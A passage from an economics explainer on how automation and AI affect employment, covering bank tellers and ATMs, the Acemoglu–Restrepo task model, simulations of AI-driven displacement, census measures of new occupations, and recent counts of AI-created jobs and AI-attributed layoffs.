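Multiplied together, those figures imply about 7 per cent fewer tellers in urban branches, so they largely explain why the jobs survived but not why their number rose. Banks also had a reason besides lower costs to open more branches. Timothy Taylor notes in Conversable Economist's *ATMs and a rising number of bank tellers* (2015) that many states were relaxing their limits on new branches in the 1980s and 1990s.

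The story about ATMs and bank tellers had already stopped being true when it became popular. In *Why ATMs didn't kill bank teller jobs, but the iPhone did*, Oks (2026) reports that the number of full-time tellers in the United States fell from 332,000 in 2010 to 164,000 in 2022. Smartphones let customers pay and deposit cheques without visiting a bank, and banks began to close branches. In *The demise of branch banking*, Keil and Ongena (2024) find that the number of branches peaked at 90,783 in 2009 and had fallen by 12 per cent by 2020, although they link the closures to mergers and weak banks as well as to technology.

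Counts that include part-time staff are higher, and they differ from one another. The University of Michigan's *Automated Teller Machine (ATM)* gives just under 300,000 tellers in 1970 and about 600,000 in 2010. Kiernan's Burning Glass Institute study, *The Case of the Vanishing Teller*, finds that the number has fallen by nearly 30 per cent since 2010, to a little over 340,000, which implies fewer than 500,000 in 2010. Oks's figures also show a long decline after 2010. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Tellers* page, updated in August 2026, gives 339,200 jobs in 2025 and projects a further fall of 13 per cent by 2035, as branches close and better cash machines take over more of the work in the remaining ones.

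Oks argues that the cash machine replaced a task inside the branch, while the phone removed the need for the branch. In terms of elasticity, the cash machine made an existing service cheaper, and banks supplied more of it. The phone offered a different way of banking that needs no tellers, however many people use it.

The bank teller's job gave rise to more skilled jobs. Banks now advertise for "universal bankers" and "relationship bankers", who have to understand loans and sell products. But Kiernan reports that the median pay for these roles has fallen from nearly $70,000 in the early 2010s to about $52,000, and that only 4 per cent of tellers move up into better-paid roles such as loan officer.

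### Why losses can come first

Even where demand is elastic, existing jobs may disappear before new ones appear. In *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, Esposito and Zhang (2026) compare two firms that use the same AI. An established software company already has customers and a queue of support requests, so it can need fewer support staff as soon as the system works. A founder using AI to write a new product may have a prototype within days, but still has to find customers, prove the product reliable and get it approved before hiring anyone. Both researchers work at micro1, an AI data company, which gives them an interest in the view that AI creates paid work.

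Esposito and Zhang's historical evidence comes from American census data on firms. Firms that first employed someone in 1978 or later had 2.6 million workers in 1978 and 45.7 million in 1998, by then 42.4 per cent of all payroll jobs. Older firms lost 5.7 million jobs over the same twenty years. So job growth in the computer age came from new firms. But old firms close and new ones open in any economy, and they accept that the totals do not isolate the effect of technology.

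They looked for that effect by comparing 84 industries. By 1982, older firms in industries more exposed to automation had clearly lost more jobs, about 5 per cent of the industry's 1978 employment for each standard step in exposure. By 1998, newer firms in those industries seemed to have added more jobs, about 6 per cent, but the margin of error was larger than the estimate, so this later gain is uncertain.

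Their simulation shows how much the effect on demand for workers depends on the speed of AI's improvement. In it, AI becomes 50 per cent more efficient in its use of computing power, and starting a new project takes less of the founder's effort. Firms hand tasks to AI wherever that is cheaper, but sales of existing products take years to grow in response to lower costs. The researchers ran the simulation twice, once with the whole efficiency gain arriving overnight and once with it spread over about seven years.

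| | Gain arrives at once | Gain spreads over seven years |
|---|---|---|
| Largest fall in paid hours | 4.58%, immediately | 0.23%, in the fourth year |
| Largest fall in real wages | 9.23% | 0.10% |
| Paid hours back to the starting level | After about 3 years | After about 7 years |
| Paid hours after 15 years | 0.32% higher | 0.32% higher |

When the gain is gradual, new products and growing sales replace most of the lost hours as they disappear. Ricardo made the same distinction in his remark about machinery "suddenly discovered". When existing products can expand their sales instantly, even the sudden gain reduces hours by only 0.07 per cent, so the large early loss comes from slow growth in sales.

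The model does not include unemployment. Wages fall until everyone who wants to work at the going rate can do so, and people work less because the pay is worse. An employer who can't cut wages by 9 per cent would probably dismiss people instead, so a real shock of this size could do more damage than the model implies. The long-run result also depends on how much leisure people choose as they grow richer. If they have a stronger taste for leisure, a sudden gain still leaves paid hours 0.52 per cent below their starting level after 15 years.

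American payroll data up to early 2026 show no sudden drop. Esposito and Zhang conclude that AI has not caused a single shock of the size they simulated. They add that payroll data are not yet enough to distinguish a gradual effect from no effect.

### Where people still do the work

The simulation's assumptions keep people in production. Each task that AI takes over still needs a fifth of its former human time for checking and correction, and every product on sale needs paid upkeep.

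The elasticity rule assumes that people still do some of the work. Suppose a trade automates nine-tenths of its work, so that output per worker rises tenfold and the price falls to a tenth. With an elasticity of 1, customers buy ten times as much and the trade keeps all its workers, who now spend the whole day on what used to be a tenth of the job. Amodei describes the same effect when he suggests that the last 10 per cent of a job expands to fill the day. If machines then take over that last tenth, the trade needs no workers, however much its customers buy. Once machines replace people completely, Bessen writes, "demand no longer affects employment".

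He thought this was rare. Of the 271 occupations in the 1950 American census, he found only one, elevator operator, that had largely disappeared by 2010 because of automation. He expected AI to keep replacing only some tasks for another ten or twenty years, because in 2019 it still failed at much of what people do. That reason is weaker now that AI can do far more. Likewise, the money customers save supports jobs only if they spend it on something that still takes human work, including any new tasks the technology creates.

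Ricardo described a case in which output rises and the demand for labour falls. A farmer who employs 100 men replaces 50 of them with horses, because the food that supported those men can feed horses that bring in a larger harvest. Ricardo thought that if the harvest grew enough, the men might find work in manufacturing or as servants, jobs that horses could not do.

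## Automated tasks and new tasks: the economists' model

Ricardo did not explain where work that horses could not do would come from, or why there would be enough of it for the displaced farmhands. Economists now usually approach these questions through a model by Daron Acemoglu of MIT and Pascual Restrepo. *The Race between Man and Machine* (2018) sets out the full theory. *Automation and New Tasks* (2019) gives a shorter version and applies it to American data since the Second World War.

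### A line of 100 tasks

*New Insights on Past and Present Impacts of Automation* (2019), a National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) summary of the second paper, uses the example of a shirt company that has to design, knit and sell its shirts and keep its accounts. For each task, the company chooses between people and machines. Acemoglu and Restrepo imagine all the tasks in an economy lined up so that people's advantage over machines grows from one end to the other. Suppose there are 100 tasks and each takes the same share of spending.

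1. Machines can do the tasks up to some point on the line, and employers use them wherever they are cheaper than people. If this threshold is at task 40, machines do tasks 1 to 40 and people do the other 60.
2. Automation raises the threshold. If it moves to task 50, people keep 50 tasks.
3. Inventors add new tasks at the top of the line, where people's advantage is greatest. Each new task replaces the oldest one at the bottom, so the line always has 100 tasks. After ten additions it runs from task 11 to task 110, and people do 60 tasks again.

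| | Machines do | People do | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | Tasks 1 to 40 | Tasks 41 to 100 | 60% |
| After automation | Tasks 1 to 50 | Tasks 51 to 100 | 50% |
| After ten new tasks | Tasks 11 to 50 | Tasks 51 to 110 | 60% |

The labour share is the part of national income that goes to workers. If the line has a length of 1, with *N* at its top and *I* at the threshold, the labour share is *N* − *I*.

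That formula holds only if each task always takes the same share of spending. In the general version, spending can shift between tasks as their costs change:

labour share = 1 / (1 + ((1 − Γ) / Γ) × (*m* / *h*)^(1 − σ))

Here Γ is the weight of human tasks in production, and *m* and *h* are the costs of a unit of effective work by machines and by humans. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how readily firms use more of one task in place of another. When σ is 1, the labour share equals Γ whatever the costs. If Γ is 0.6, σ is 0.8 and a unit of effective work costs twice as much from people as from machines, the labour share is about 63 per cent. It is above 60 per cent because firms cannot easily do without the human tasks and have to pay the higher price.

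Total wages, or the wage bill, equal output multiplied by the labour share. Acemoglu and Restrepo use this to separate three effects of technology on the demand for labour. The displacement effect is the fall in demand when machines take over tasks that people did. The productivity effect is the rise in demand for people in the remaining tasks, because automation makes the economy richer. An example is the invented economy, where households saved money on cloth and hired more nurses. The reinstatement effect is the rise in demand for labour when new tasks appear that people do better or more cheaply than machines. The NBER summary gives the example of the internet, which probably reduced the need for corporate librarians but created work for web page designers and people who help sites rank well in search engines.

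### Mediocre machines and brilliant ones

Moving the threshold from task 40 to task 50 cut the labour share from 0.6 to 0.5. If output was initially 100, the wage bill was 60, and output now has to reach 120 to keep it at 60. Automation on this scale therefore lowers the wage bill unless output rises by at least 20 per cent.

Automation raises output more when machines are much cheaper than workers. With equal spending on each task and a fixed number of workers and machines, automating a tenth of the tasks multiplies output by the ratio of human to machine cost, raised to the power of 0.1. The ratio is an average over the change, because wages and machine prices move as tasks are automated.

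| Machines' cost as a share of people's | Output | Wage bill (60 before) |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 101 | 51 |
| 50% | 107 | 54 |
| 5% | 135 | 67 |

Automation raises the total wage bill only if machines do the work for less than about a sixth of what people cost. This is why Acemoglu and Restrepo worry more about mediocre automation, which they call "so-so", than about brilliant automation. A telephone menu that costs slightly less than a receptionist replaces the receptionist and makes almost nobody richer. A machine that does the same work for a twentieth of the cost displaces just as many people, but it also creates enough income to raise demand for other workers.

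Productivity gains from automation do less to protect workers' pay as the human share of tasks shrinks. To keep total pay constant, output has to rise by 20 per cent when the labour share falls from 0.6 to 0.5, but it has to double when the share falls from 0.2 to 0.1. In a simulation of the same kind of model, *Occupational Tasks, Automation, and Economic Growth* (2025) shows the labour share falling steadily as automation spreads and collapsing once automation is complete, while output continues.

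The table also leaves out changes over time. Cheaper production raises the return on machines, so investors build more of them, and the extra machines raise the productivity of the people working with them. In the 2018 paper, wages can therefore rise in the long run even if automation lowers them at first. Suppose machines start at half the cost of people and investors add more until the return falls back to its old level. By the table's arithmetic, wages would end up about 15 per cent higher, compared with 11 per cent lower in the middle row. But the economy would need about 70 per cent more machines, which could take many years to build, and the labour share would still be 50 per cent.

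*Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) reports that the American labour share fell from 67.8 per cent in 1987 to 58.4 per cent in 2019, and estimates that further automation would lower it again but raise average wages. Wages would rise because automating one more task adds a lot to output when a country has many machines for each worker but few tasks for them to do. The estimate assumes competitive markets. Even if average wages rose, wages could fall in some industries, and income would become less equal because few people own most of the capital.

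For AI, the result also depends on how closely it can substitute for people. In the model of *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), the change in wages equals the productivity effect minus the displacement effect. If AI is only a moderate substitute, wages rise while the labour share falls. If it is a perfect substitute, the displacement effect exceeds the productivity effect and wages fall as well.

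### American labour demand since 1947

Acemoglu and Restrepo measured labour demand as total wages per person in the population. Some of the growth in labour demand came from higher productivity, and some came from work moving between industries, as when Americans left farms for factories. They then estimated how much displacement and reinstatement had contributed. The table gives the results in percentage points a year.

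| | 1947–1987 | 1987–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in total wages per head | 2.5 | 1.33 |
| Displacement effect | −0.48 | −0.70 |
| Reinstatement effect | +0.47 | +0.35 |
| Displacement and reinstatement together | −0.01 | −0.35 |

Machines took over a good deal of work in the four decades after the Second World War, but new tasks made up for almost all of it. After 1987 machines displaced labour faster, and new tasks replaced the lost work more slowly. The change was greatest in manufacturing, where displacement cut the demand for labour by about 30 per cent in thirty years. Total wages per head have hardly grown since 2000.

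Growth in wages per head fell by 1.17 percentage points, and the worse balance between lost and new tasks directly accounts for 0.34 of them, less than a third. Most of the rest reflects slower productivity growth, which averaged 1.54 per cent a year after 1987. The two causes may be related, since so-so automation displaces people without making the economy much more productive. Still, these figures do not fit the idea that highly capable machines left people with little to do.

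### How they infer tasks nobody counted

No statistical agency records how many tasks machines take over each year, so Acemoglu and Restrepo inferred changes in tasks from the labour shares of about 60 industries. If wages had risen relative to the cost of machines, they used the general formula, with σ at 0.8, to remove the part of the change in labour share due to that rise. They attributed the rest to changes in tasks, counting an unexplained fall in an industry's labour share as displacement and an unexplained rise as reinstatement.

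Suppose two industries each pay half of the country's wages. Over five years, the labour share falls by 4 per cent more than costs can explain in one industry, and rises by 2 per cent more than costs can explain in the other. The method then gives a displacement effect of 2 per cent and a reinstatement effect of 1 per cent for the country.

This method assumes that in any five-year period an industry either automates or creates new tasks, but not both. If banks automate their counters while hiring people to sell mortgages, the industry's labour share may stay steady, and the method would then record neither change. The estimates of automation and new tasks are therefore too low when both happen together. The difference between the two estimates is more reliable, because cancellation within an industry lowers both by the same amount.

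The method also assumes that nothing else moves the labour share. But the share can fall without automation, for example when a dominant firm raises its prices without raising pay, or when a company sends its assembly work abroad. Wossnig (2026) notes in *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* that the economist Matthew Rognlie attributed much of the measured rise in capital's share of income to housing and higher profit margins. Any such change within an industry would make displacement look larger than it was.

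Acemoglu and Restrepo checked their estimates against more direct evidence. Industries that had adopted more robots showed more displacement, and those with more new job titles showed more reinstatement. This is good evidence that the unexplained changes are related to tasks, but it does not show that tasks explain all of them. Direct measures also have problems. Esposito and Zhang, who compared industries using patents to measure automation, estimated that older firms' job losses by 1998 were 9.4 per cent of 1978 employment per standard step in exposure. The estimate fell to 0.9 per cent once they allowed for technology that helps workers do their jobs, and neither figure is clearly different from zero.

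The decomposition also does not measure the number of jobs. A reinstatement effect of 1 per cent could come from many new clerks or a few highly paid engineers, as long as their total pay is the same.

### Do new tasks go to people?

Acemoglu and Restrepo write that new tasks *always* raise the labour share and the demand for labour. This follows from their definition of new tasks as those in which people have a comparative advantage. Here, that means it costs employers less to use people than machines for the work, given what each would produce elsewhere.

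If machines did the ten new tasks in the example, they would do 50 of the 100 tasks on the new line, the same number as before, and the labour share would stay at 50 per cent. The economy would be richer, and people might gain something from that, but there would be no reinstatement.

The usual reason to expect people to have the advantage in new tasks is that nobody has yet worked out a standard way to do them. Engineers used to need a settled procedure before they could build a machine to follow it, so people did the work first. This fits the post-war period, when new tasks raised labour demand by almost half a per cent a year. The argument is weaker for AI systems that can work without a settled procedure.

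Even when people do get the new tasks, some workers may benefit well before others. In an extension of the 2018 model, skilled workers have the advantage in new tasks, and others can take them on only as the work becomes more standardised. Faster automation and faster creation of new tasks can therefore both increase inequality for a time. *Tasks at Work* (Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo, 2026) extends the framework to many groups of workers. In this version, displaced workers compete for other tasks with the people who already do them, so automation can lower the pay of people whose own work machines cannot do.

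*Displacement Is Endogenous* (October 2026) simulates what might happen if machines compete for each new opening. Its AI workers cost 70 per cent of the human wage and apply for the same jobs as about 300 people. Firms respond to the cheaper labour by expanding from 250 positions to 312, but 12 fewer people have jobs at the end than in the same economy without AI, and the unemployment rate is 4.1 percentage points higher.

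Dismissals explain only part of the loss. Of the 21.5 people whom firms dismiss in an average run, 20.2 find work again at some point, though not all of them keep it. AI also applies for jobs several times as often as people do and wins many of them. Even when the researchers banned dismissals, AI reduced employment by five people. The simulation has no tasks in which people have an advantage, so it shows how much the usual optimistic result depends on assuming that such tasks exist.

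### Why inventors would create new tasks

Firms pay for the research that raises the threshold, but they could pay for research into new tasks instead. In the 2018 model, a fixed number of scientists work on whichever kind of invention earns more, and their choices tend to restore the balance between automation and new tasks.

1. A burst of automation makes labour cheap relative to what the economy produces.
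2. Cheap labour makes further automation less profitable, because replacing a worker now saves less. It makes new tasks more profitable, because employers can staff them at low cost.
3. Scientists move from automation to new tasks. Demand for labour recovers until both kinds of research pay equally well.

In the example, the threshold and the top of the line would then advance at the same pace, and the labour share would stay constant. In a 2018 brief for MIT, *The Race between man and machine*, Acemoglu and Restrepo call this a powerful force towards balanced growth, but concede that it is not guaranteed to be strong enough.

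In the economists' model, the economy corrects itself after a temporary burst of automation, but this self-correction can fail in two ways. If machines are cheap enough relative to wages in the long run, creating new tasks for people is never profitable, and machines end up doing everything. If automation research becomes permanently easier, as it may with AI, the economy can still settle into balance, but with a lower labour share than before.

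Employers may also have too strong an incentive to automate. Suppose a factory pays $30 an hour to a worker who could produce only $20 of output an hour elsewhere. A machine that does the same work for $25 an hour saves the factory $5 an hour. But the economy as a whole loses $5 an hour, because the machine costs $25 and the displaced worker produces only $20 elsewhere.

The American figures do not support a strong self-correction. Displacement sped up after 1987, which should have drawn inventors towards new tasks, but reinstatement fell from 0.47 to 0.35 per cent a year. Either the correction takes longer than thirty years, or something else outweighed it, such as computers making automation easier to invent.

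### Simulating AI with weak and strong reinstatement

Leonard Wossnig, a computer scientist at University College London, put the reinstatement effect into a simulated economy in June 2026. At the start, workers receive about three-quarters of national income and machines do half of the tasks. Over the simulation, robots come to do about 95 per cent of routine tasks, and AI about 99 per cent of cognitive ones.

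If no new tasks appear, the labour share settles at about 40 per cent. If new tasks balance automation, it settles at about 60 per cent. The share stays as high as 40 per cent with so few tasks left for people because Wossnig sets the elasticity of substitution between people and machines at 0.6, so firms cannot easily do without the last human tasks and pay more for them. Output is somewhat lower with more new tasks, because wage earners save less than owners of capital and so the economy builds fewer machines.

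Unemployment varies much more. If there are no new tasks and much of the displaced labour ends up out of work, unemployment heads towards half of the workforce. With balanced reinstatement, it settles between 10 and 20 per cent after a higher peak during the transition. Amodei warned of the same range within the next few years, while Wossnig's figure describes an economy that has finished adjusting. Wossnig concludes that optimists and pessimists could agree that the technology is powerful and still disagree about the balance between displacement and new tasks.

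His unemployment figures depend on the fraction of displaced labour that becomes unemployed instead of accepting lower pay, which nobody has measured for AI. He uses 0.3 as his central value. Moving it between 0.1 and 0.5 changes the unemployment rate by more than 20 percentage points, so the simulation does not establish whether a rate of 10 or 30 per cent is more likely.

Wossnig's central value for the strength of reinstatement is one half, taken from Acemoglu and Restrepo's estimates for the period since 1987. *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (2026) draws on the same research to assume that new roles will replace between 50 and 80 per cent of the jobs lost to AI agents, which are systems that carry out long pieces of work on their own. In its lowest scenario, about 58,000 positions are lost and between 29,000 and 46,000 are created. It also lists seventeen kinds of work that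 AI agents create, such as clinical AI supervisor and senior AI-augmented paralegal, based partly on job advertisements, which show only that such jobs exist. The paper describes the 50 to 80 per cent range as a plausible bound, not a measured figure.

The ratio of one half is also the least certain part of the historical estimates. If industries often automated and created new tasks in the same five-year period, both effects were larger than the figures show, and the ratio between them was closer to one. Adding half a percentage point a year to each would raise it from 50 to 71 per cent. From 1947 to 1987 it was 98 per cent even without that correction. Forecasters who expect AI to resemble the post-war decades will therefore predict that new tasks will replace almost all the lost work, while those who expect it to resemble the years since 1987 will predict that they will replace about half.

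## How many new occupations have appeared, and how skilled they are

No agency counts tasks, so Acemoglu and Restrepo had to infer new ones from wages. Job titles are better recorded, because Americans describe their occupation in their own words on census forms and the US Census Bureau sorts the answers using an index of 30,000 to 35,000 titles. Lin (2011), in *Technological Adaptation, Cities, and New Work*, introduced the idea of comparing successive official occupation lists and treating titles that appear only in the later one as new work. Lin found more new work in places that already had many graduates and a wide mix of industries.

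### How a job gets into the index

When census staff repeatedly find a job title that is not in the index, managers decide whether it is distinct and common enough to add. A job may exist long before its title enters the index. Orville and Wilbur Wright each gave their occupation as bicycle merchant in the 1900 census and as aeroplane inventor in 1910, but "Airplane designer" entered the index only in 1950. "Mental-health counselor" entered in 1970 and "Sommelier" in 2010, although people had done both jobs earlier under more general titles.

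Many additions to the index only reword existing job titles. To exclude these, Autor, Chin and colleagues (2024), in *New Frontiers*, compared each edition from 1930 to 2018 with the previous one by computer, then checked the results by hand. They kept a job title only if it added a specialisation, a tool or method, or a professional or educational requirement. For example, they rejected "Software applications developer" because "Software developer" was already in the index.

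They also looked up the job titles in a large collection of digitised books. The typical new title entered the index in the decade when it appeared most often in books, or in the decade before. Its use then fell by 20 to 50 per cent over the next three to five decades.

This step removes renamed jobs, but it doesn't settle the harder question of how different a job must be to count as new. A solar electrician is an electrician with extra skills for one kind of installation. "Technician, fingernail", which was added in 2000, reflects the growth of an existing small trade. Autor and colleagues accept that most new work is of these two kinds and that very little is a new human activity.

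### How many people do new work

About 60 per cent of Americans at work in 2018 had job titles added to the index since 1940. The share was 74 per cent among professionals and 46 per cent among production workers. Autor and colleagues had to estimate these figures because the Census Bureau does not publish the number of people with each title. They used Lin's method, which divides an occupation's workers evenly among its titles. If ten of an occupation's 200 titles are new, the method counts 5 per cent of its workers as doing new work.

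A title that has just entered the index probably has fewer workers than an established one, so Lin's method is likely to count too many workers in new jobs. Autor, Chin and colleagues (2026) tested the method in *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?* They used confidential responses to the American Community Survey, a large Census Bureau survey, and matched each person's own job description to the closest title in the index. Between 2011 and 2023, 18.3 per cent of workers had jobs with titles introduced since 1970, compared with about one in three by Lin's method.

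The 60 per cent figure is therefore probably too high as well, though perhaps by a smaller proportion, because job titles from the 1940s and 1950s have had more time to gain workers. The 18.3 per cent figure may be slightly low, because the researchers counted doubtful matches as old work.

In 1950, 7.2 per cent of workers had job titles that had appeared since 1930. At that pace, five decades would have produced 18 per cent, almost exactly the figure for 2018. Autor and colleagues warn that this does not show new work was equally common in both periods, because the number of people in new titles does not build up at a steady rate. Still, the comparison gives no sign that new kinds of jobs had stopped appearing by 2018.

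None of these shares measures a net gain in jobs. In the invented economy of 100 workers, the four people who ended up repairing looms or designing patterns made up 4.1 per cent of the 97 still at work, but total employment had fallen by three. If the builders and nurses had hired nobody extra, only 89 people would have had jobs, and the share in new work would have risen to 4.5 per cent. The index doesn't measure net change either, because the Census Bureau rarely removes titles that people have stopped using and so keeps no record of occupations that disappear.

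### From the middle of the pay scale to both ends

Between 1940 and 1980, new work appeared in much the same occupations as existing work. In 1950, more than four in ten people with new job titles worked in production or clerical jobs, near the middle of the pay scale. In the 2011–2023 survey, more than four in ten were professionals or managers, the two best-paid groups.

After 1980, new professional jobs for graduates made up for the whole decline in their new middle-paid jobs. For people with no more than a high-school education, most of the replacement came in low-paid health and personal services, along with a few more professional jobs. "Artificial intelligence specialist" and "Amusement park worker" both entered the index in 2000, and both count as new work. The total is therefore a poor guide to skill unless one also looks at which occupations the titles belong to.

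Technology is only one source of new titles. Autor and colleagues used a language model to sort them and classed a little over half as linked to technology. Those titles account for only a third of the people in new work today, down from 46 per cent in 1950. Changes in what people buy explain some of the rest. As the age structure of the American population changed after 1980, demand shifted towards particular services, and new titles appeared faster in the occupations that provide them, such as practical nursing and waiting at table. After 1990, import competition from China eliminated manufacturing jobs and slowed the appearance of new specialities in exposed occupations, where the displaced workers might have found work.

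### Inventions that aid workers and inventions that replace them

Autor and colleagues call an invention augmentation if it improves what an occupation produces or lets it produce something new, and automation if it does tasks that workers used to do. To separate the two, they compared the text of every American patent for an invention from 1920 to 2018 with two descriptions of each occupation.

1. The titles in the census index describe an occupation's output. A patent whose text closely resembles those titles counts as augmentation. A 1999 patent for strengthening and repairing fingernails matches the group of occupations that includes nail technicians.
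2. The government's *Dictionary of Occupational Titles* describes the tasks that workers perform. A patent whose text closely resembles those descriptions counts as automation. A 1976 patent for an automatic mail-processing machine matches mail handlers.
3. For each occupation and decade, the researchers kept the closest 15 per cent of matches and gave more weight to patents that later patents often cite.

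The comparison is based on meaning, so a patent can match an occupation without sharing any words with its description. A patent can also count as both augmentation and automation. For example, one for storing confidential information helps computer scientists and replaces part of billing clerks' work. Occupations with a lot of augmentation usually have a lot of automation too.

New titles appeared faster in occupations with more augmentation. Once the researchers allowed for augmentation, the amount of automation made no clear difference to the number of new titles. One weakness of the first test is that the index supplies both the new titles and the text that identifies augmentation, so the researchers repeated it after removing each decade's new titles before matching the patents. The results were similar.

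A correlation could still arise if growing demand for an occupation's services both attracted inventors and led employers to create new specialities. To address this, the researchers used breakthrough patents, which differ from patents of the previous five years but resemble those of the following ten. A breakthrough sets off a wave of related patents about twenty years later, and few people can foresee when it will come. An occupation's exposure to such a wave should therefore depend little on current demand for its services. Using only this source of variation, the researchers still found that augmentation led to new titles and that automation had no clear effect on them. The table shows the estimated effect of 10 per cent more patents of each kind over a decade.

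| | 1940–1980 | 1980–2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Augmentation: new titles | +2.5% | +1.5% |
| Augmentation: employment | +0.52% | +0.28% |
| Automation: employment | −0.28% (not clearly different from zero) | −0.51% |

Since 1980, augmentation has created less new work and fewer jobs than before, and automation has destroyed more. The margins of error in the table are wide enough that the effects could be the same in both periods, but simpler comparisons that do not rely on breakthroughs show a clearer weakening of augmentation. This agrees with Acemoglu and Restrepo's finding, from quite different data, that the reinstatement effect has shrunk.

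All of these results come from comparing occupations with one another. They show that augmentation moves employment towards the occupations it aids, but not whether the country as a whole ends up with more jobs. Automation does not create new work in the occupation whose tasks it takes over, but the results do not rule out new work in other occupations. For example, the patent that replaced part of the billing clerks' work may have created specialities among computer scientists.

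### Who does new work, and what it pays

In the survey that gave the 18.3 per cent figure, people under 30 are the most likely to do new work and people aged 55 to 64 the least, so new work is less likely to help older displaced workers such as the 55-year-old weaver. New work is also more common in cities and among women. Among workers of the same age and sex in the same occupation, industry and county, those with advanced degrees are 2.9 percentage points more likely to do new work than those who stopped at high school.

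People in new work earn about 17 per cent more on average than everyone else, mostly because new job titles are concentrated in well-paid occupations. Compared with similar people in the same occupation, industry and county, they earn 1.8 per cent more. The difference is nearly 4 per cent for titles linked to technology and about 1 per cent for the others.

Autor and colleagues attribute the premium to scarcity. Few people know how to do a new job, so employers pay extra. As more people learn it, the premium should fade. The next table covers 2011 to 2023 and compares pay in jobs of different ages with pay in jobs that already existed in 1970. The figures are in log points, which are almost the same as percentages for gaps this small.

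| Title entered the index | All new work | Linked to technology | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–2018 | 4.7 | 9.1 | 3.0 |
| 1980–2000 | 1.6 | 3.9 | 0.9 |
| 1970–1980 | −0.8 | About 0 | −1.3 |

The pattern is consistent with a premium that disappears within about forty years. It is also consistent with jobs from the 1970s never having paid extra and recent ones always doing so. The researchers think this less likely, because the premium is smaller for older titles in both categories, and they see no reason why recent jobs of both kinds should be inherently better paid. They can't tell how much of the decline came from more people learning the skills and how much from employers needing them less. MIT's *What makes new work different from more work?*, a summary for general readers, describes the technology premium as the more persistent of the two. It is larger at every age, but it has also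 disappeared for titles from the 1970s.

New work may also attract people who would have earned more anyway. To examine this, the researchers followed workers from the 1940 census to the 1950 census. Of those in new work in 1940, 19 per cent were in new work in 1950, compared with 7.2 per cent of those who had been in older jobs. Some had moved to job titles that did not exist in 1940. People who had done new work in 1940 also earned slightly more in 1950, after allowing for their 1940 pay. This suggests they had learned something useful, though unmeasured talent could also explain the difference.

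Governments can create new work without intending to. During the Second World War, the United States paid for large factories in places that had not been major manufacturing centres. In 1940, counties that would get a plant worth at least $10 million had the same share of workers in new job titles as similar counties without one, but by 1950 their share was 0.35 percentage points higher. Almost all of the extra new work was linked to technology, and much of it seems to have gone to people who already lived there.

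### Counting the jobs AI has created

The Census Bureau last updated its index in 2018, so neither paper covers jobs that have appeared since ChatGPT's release. To study these jobs, researchers use online career profiles, payroll statistics and company announcements. These sources are more up to date, but they make it harder to tell a new job from a new name for an old one.

The largest estimate comes from The Economist's *The jobs apocalypse is postponed. An AI jobs boom is here*, published in September 2026, which estimates that AI has created around one million jobs in the United States. Companies there have attributed about 200,000 layoffs to AI since mid-2023. The million is roughly the sum of two figures. Five industries involved in building data centres, the warehouses of computers that run AI, have added about 320,000 more jobs since 2023 than wider trends would suggest. Engineers,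 software developers, mathematicians and data scientists have gained about 730,000 more jobs since 2022 than if they had grown only as fast as other professionals.

The Economist acknowledges that AI did not create every one of these jobs. Another problem is that AI may also affect the jobs used for comparison. If firms hire fewer accountants because of AI, professional employment as a whole grows more slowly, and engineering employment appears further above trend even if firms hire no extra engineers. Part of the 730,000 could therefore reflect jobs that AI prevented elsewhere.

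Other counts start from job titles. LinkedIn estimates that the United States gained about 640,000 jobs specific to AI between 2023 and 2025, and nearly half a million in data centres. The World Economic Forum's *Jobs and the Future of Work* (2026), discussing the global workforce, gives larger figures of 1.3 million new roles such as AI engineer and data annotator, and more than 600,000 data-centre jobs. Gad Levanon of the Burning Glass Institute estimates that jobs that would not exist without AI make up about 1 per cent of professional jobs, or on the order of a million. These two figures fit together only loosely, since a million is 1 per cent of 100 million and the whole country has about 160 million jobs of all kinds.

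The two title counts share a source, because Levanon's database consists mostly of LinkedIn career histories, so they don't independently confirm each other. An AI engineer may appear both in LinkedIn's 640,000 and among The Economist's professionals, and adding the two figures would count that person twice. A count of AI jobs may also rise when a software developer changes their profile to "AI engineer", even though nobody has created a job. The census index researchers spent much of their effort removing changes of that kind.

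Some of the work seems to be new. PYMNTS's *Meet the Jobs That Didn't Exist Before AI* (2026) reports that the software company Box has added 13 job categories in two years. They include model evaluators, who work out which AI model suits a given purpose, and forward-deployed engineers, who get AI systems working inside customers' businesses. Monthly advertisements for forward-deployed engineers across the market rose by more than 800 per cent between January and September 2025, though a rise that large usually means there were few to begin with.

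These are skilled jobs, but demand for them might fall if AI became easier to install and use. Box, for example, created the forward-deployed role because its customers could not get AI working on their own. Data annotators, who label training material for AI systems and judge the systems' answers, are harder to classify by skill. Labelling photographs of traffic lights takes little training, but judging a medical answer may require a doctor.

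The engineers and software developers in the 730,000 are skilled workers in occupations that are decades old. So are most of the electricians and cooling specialists who build data centres. The estimates therefore include many skilled jobs but far fewer new kinds of job. The number of paralegals, also an existing occupation, rose by about 11 per cent between 2023 and 2025, which The Economist mentions as possible evidence that AI increases demand for legal services by making them cheaper.

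### Layoffs that companies blame on AI

Economists at the investment bank Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, an average of about 5,000 a month (Lichtenberg 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*). American employers lay off or dismiss about 1.7 million people in a typical month.

The count of 200,000 layoffs leaves out hiring freezes and jobs left unfilled when somebody retires, so comparing it with a million new jobs may make the balance look better than it is. The Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US calculated a shortfall of 1.5 million white-collar jobs. If AI caused most of that shortfall, the losses would outweigh the million new jobs, but nobody has worked out AI's share.

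The layoff figures can also be too high, because a company may cut staff to pay for AI without having any system that does their work. Andy Challenger, of the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, said in April 2026 that the money for those roles is going to AI whether or not AI is taking over the roles themselves. His firm's monthly count swings widely. Employers blamed AI for a record 38,579 planned cuts in May 2026, about 40 per cent of the month's total, and for only 1,265 in October. The work that AI can do did not shrink between May and October, so the count must partly reflect what companies choose to say about their cuts.

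Goldman's economists also modeled the effect directly, and in June 2026 they estimated that AI was reducing employment in the industries it affects by about 11,000 jobs a month on balance.

### Jobs that depend on a building boom

According to Fortune (2026), Goldman's economists estimated in June that data-centre construction had added 212,000 jobs since 2022 and was adding about 9,000 a month, nearly enough to offset the 11,000. By December they put the total at 319,000. That is an increase of about 18,000 a month, twice the June rate, so either building sped up or the economists revised their method.

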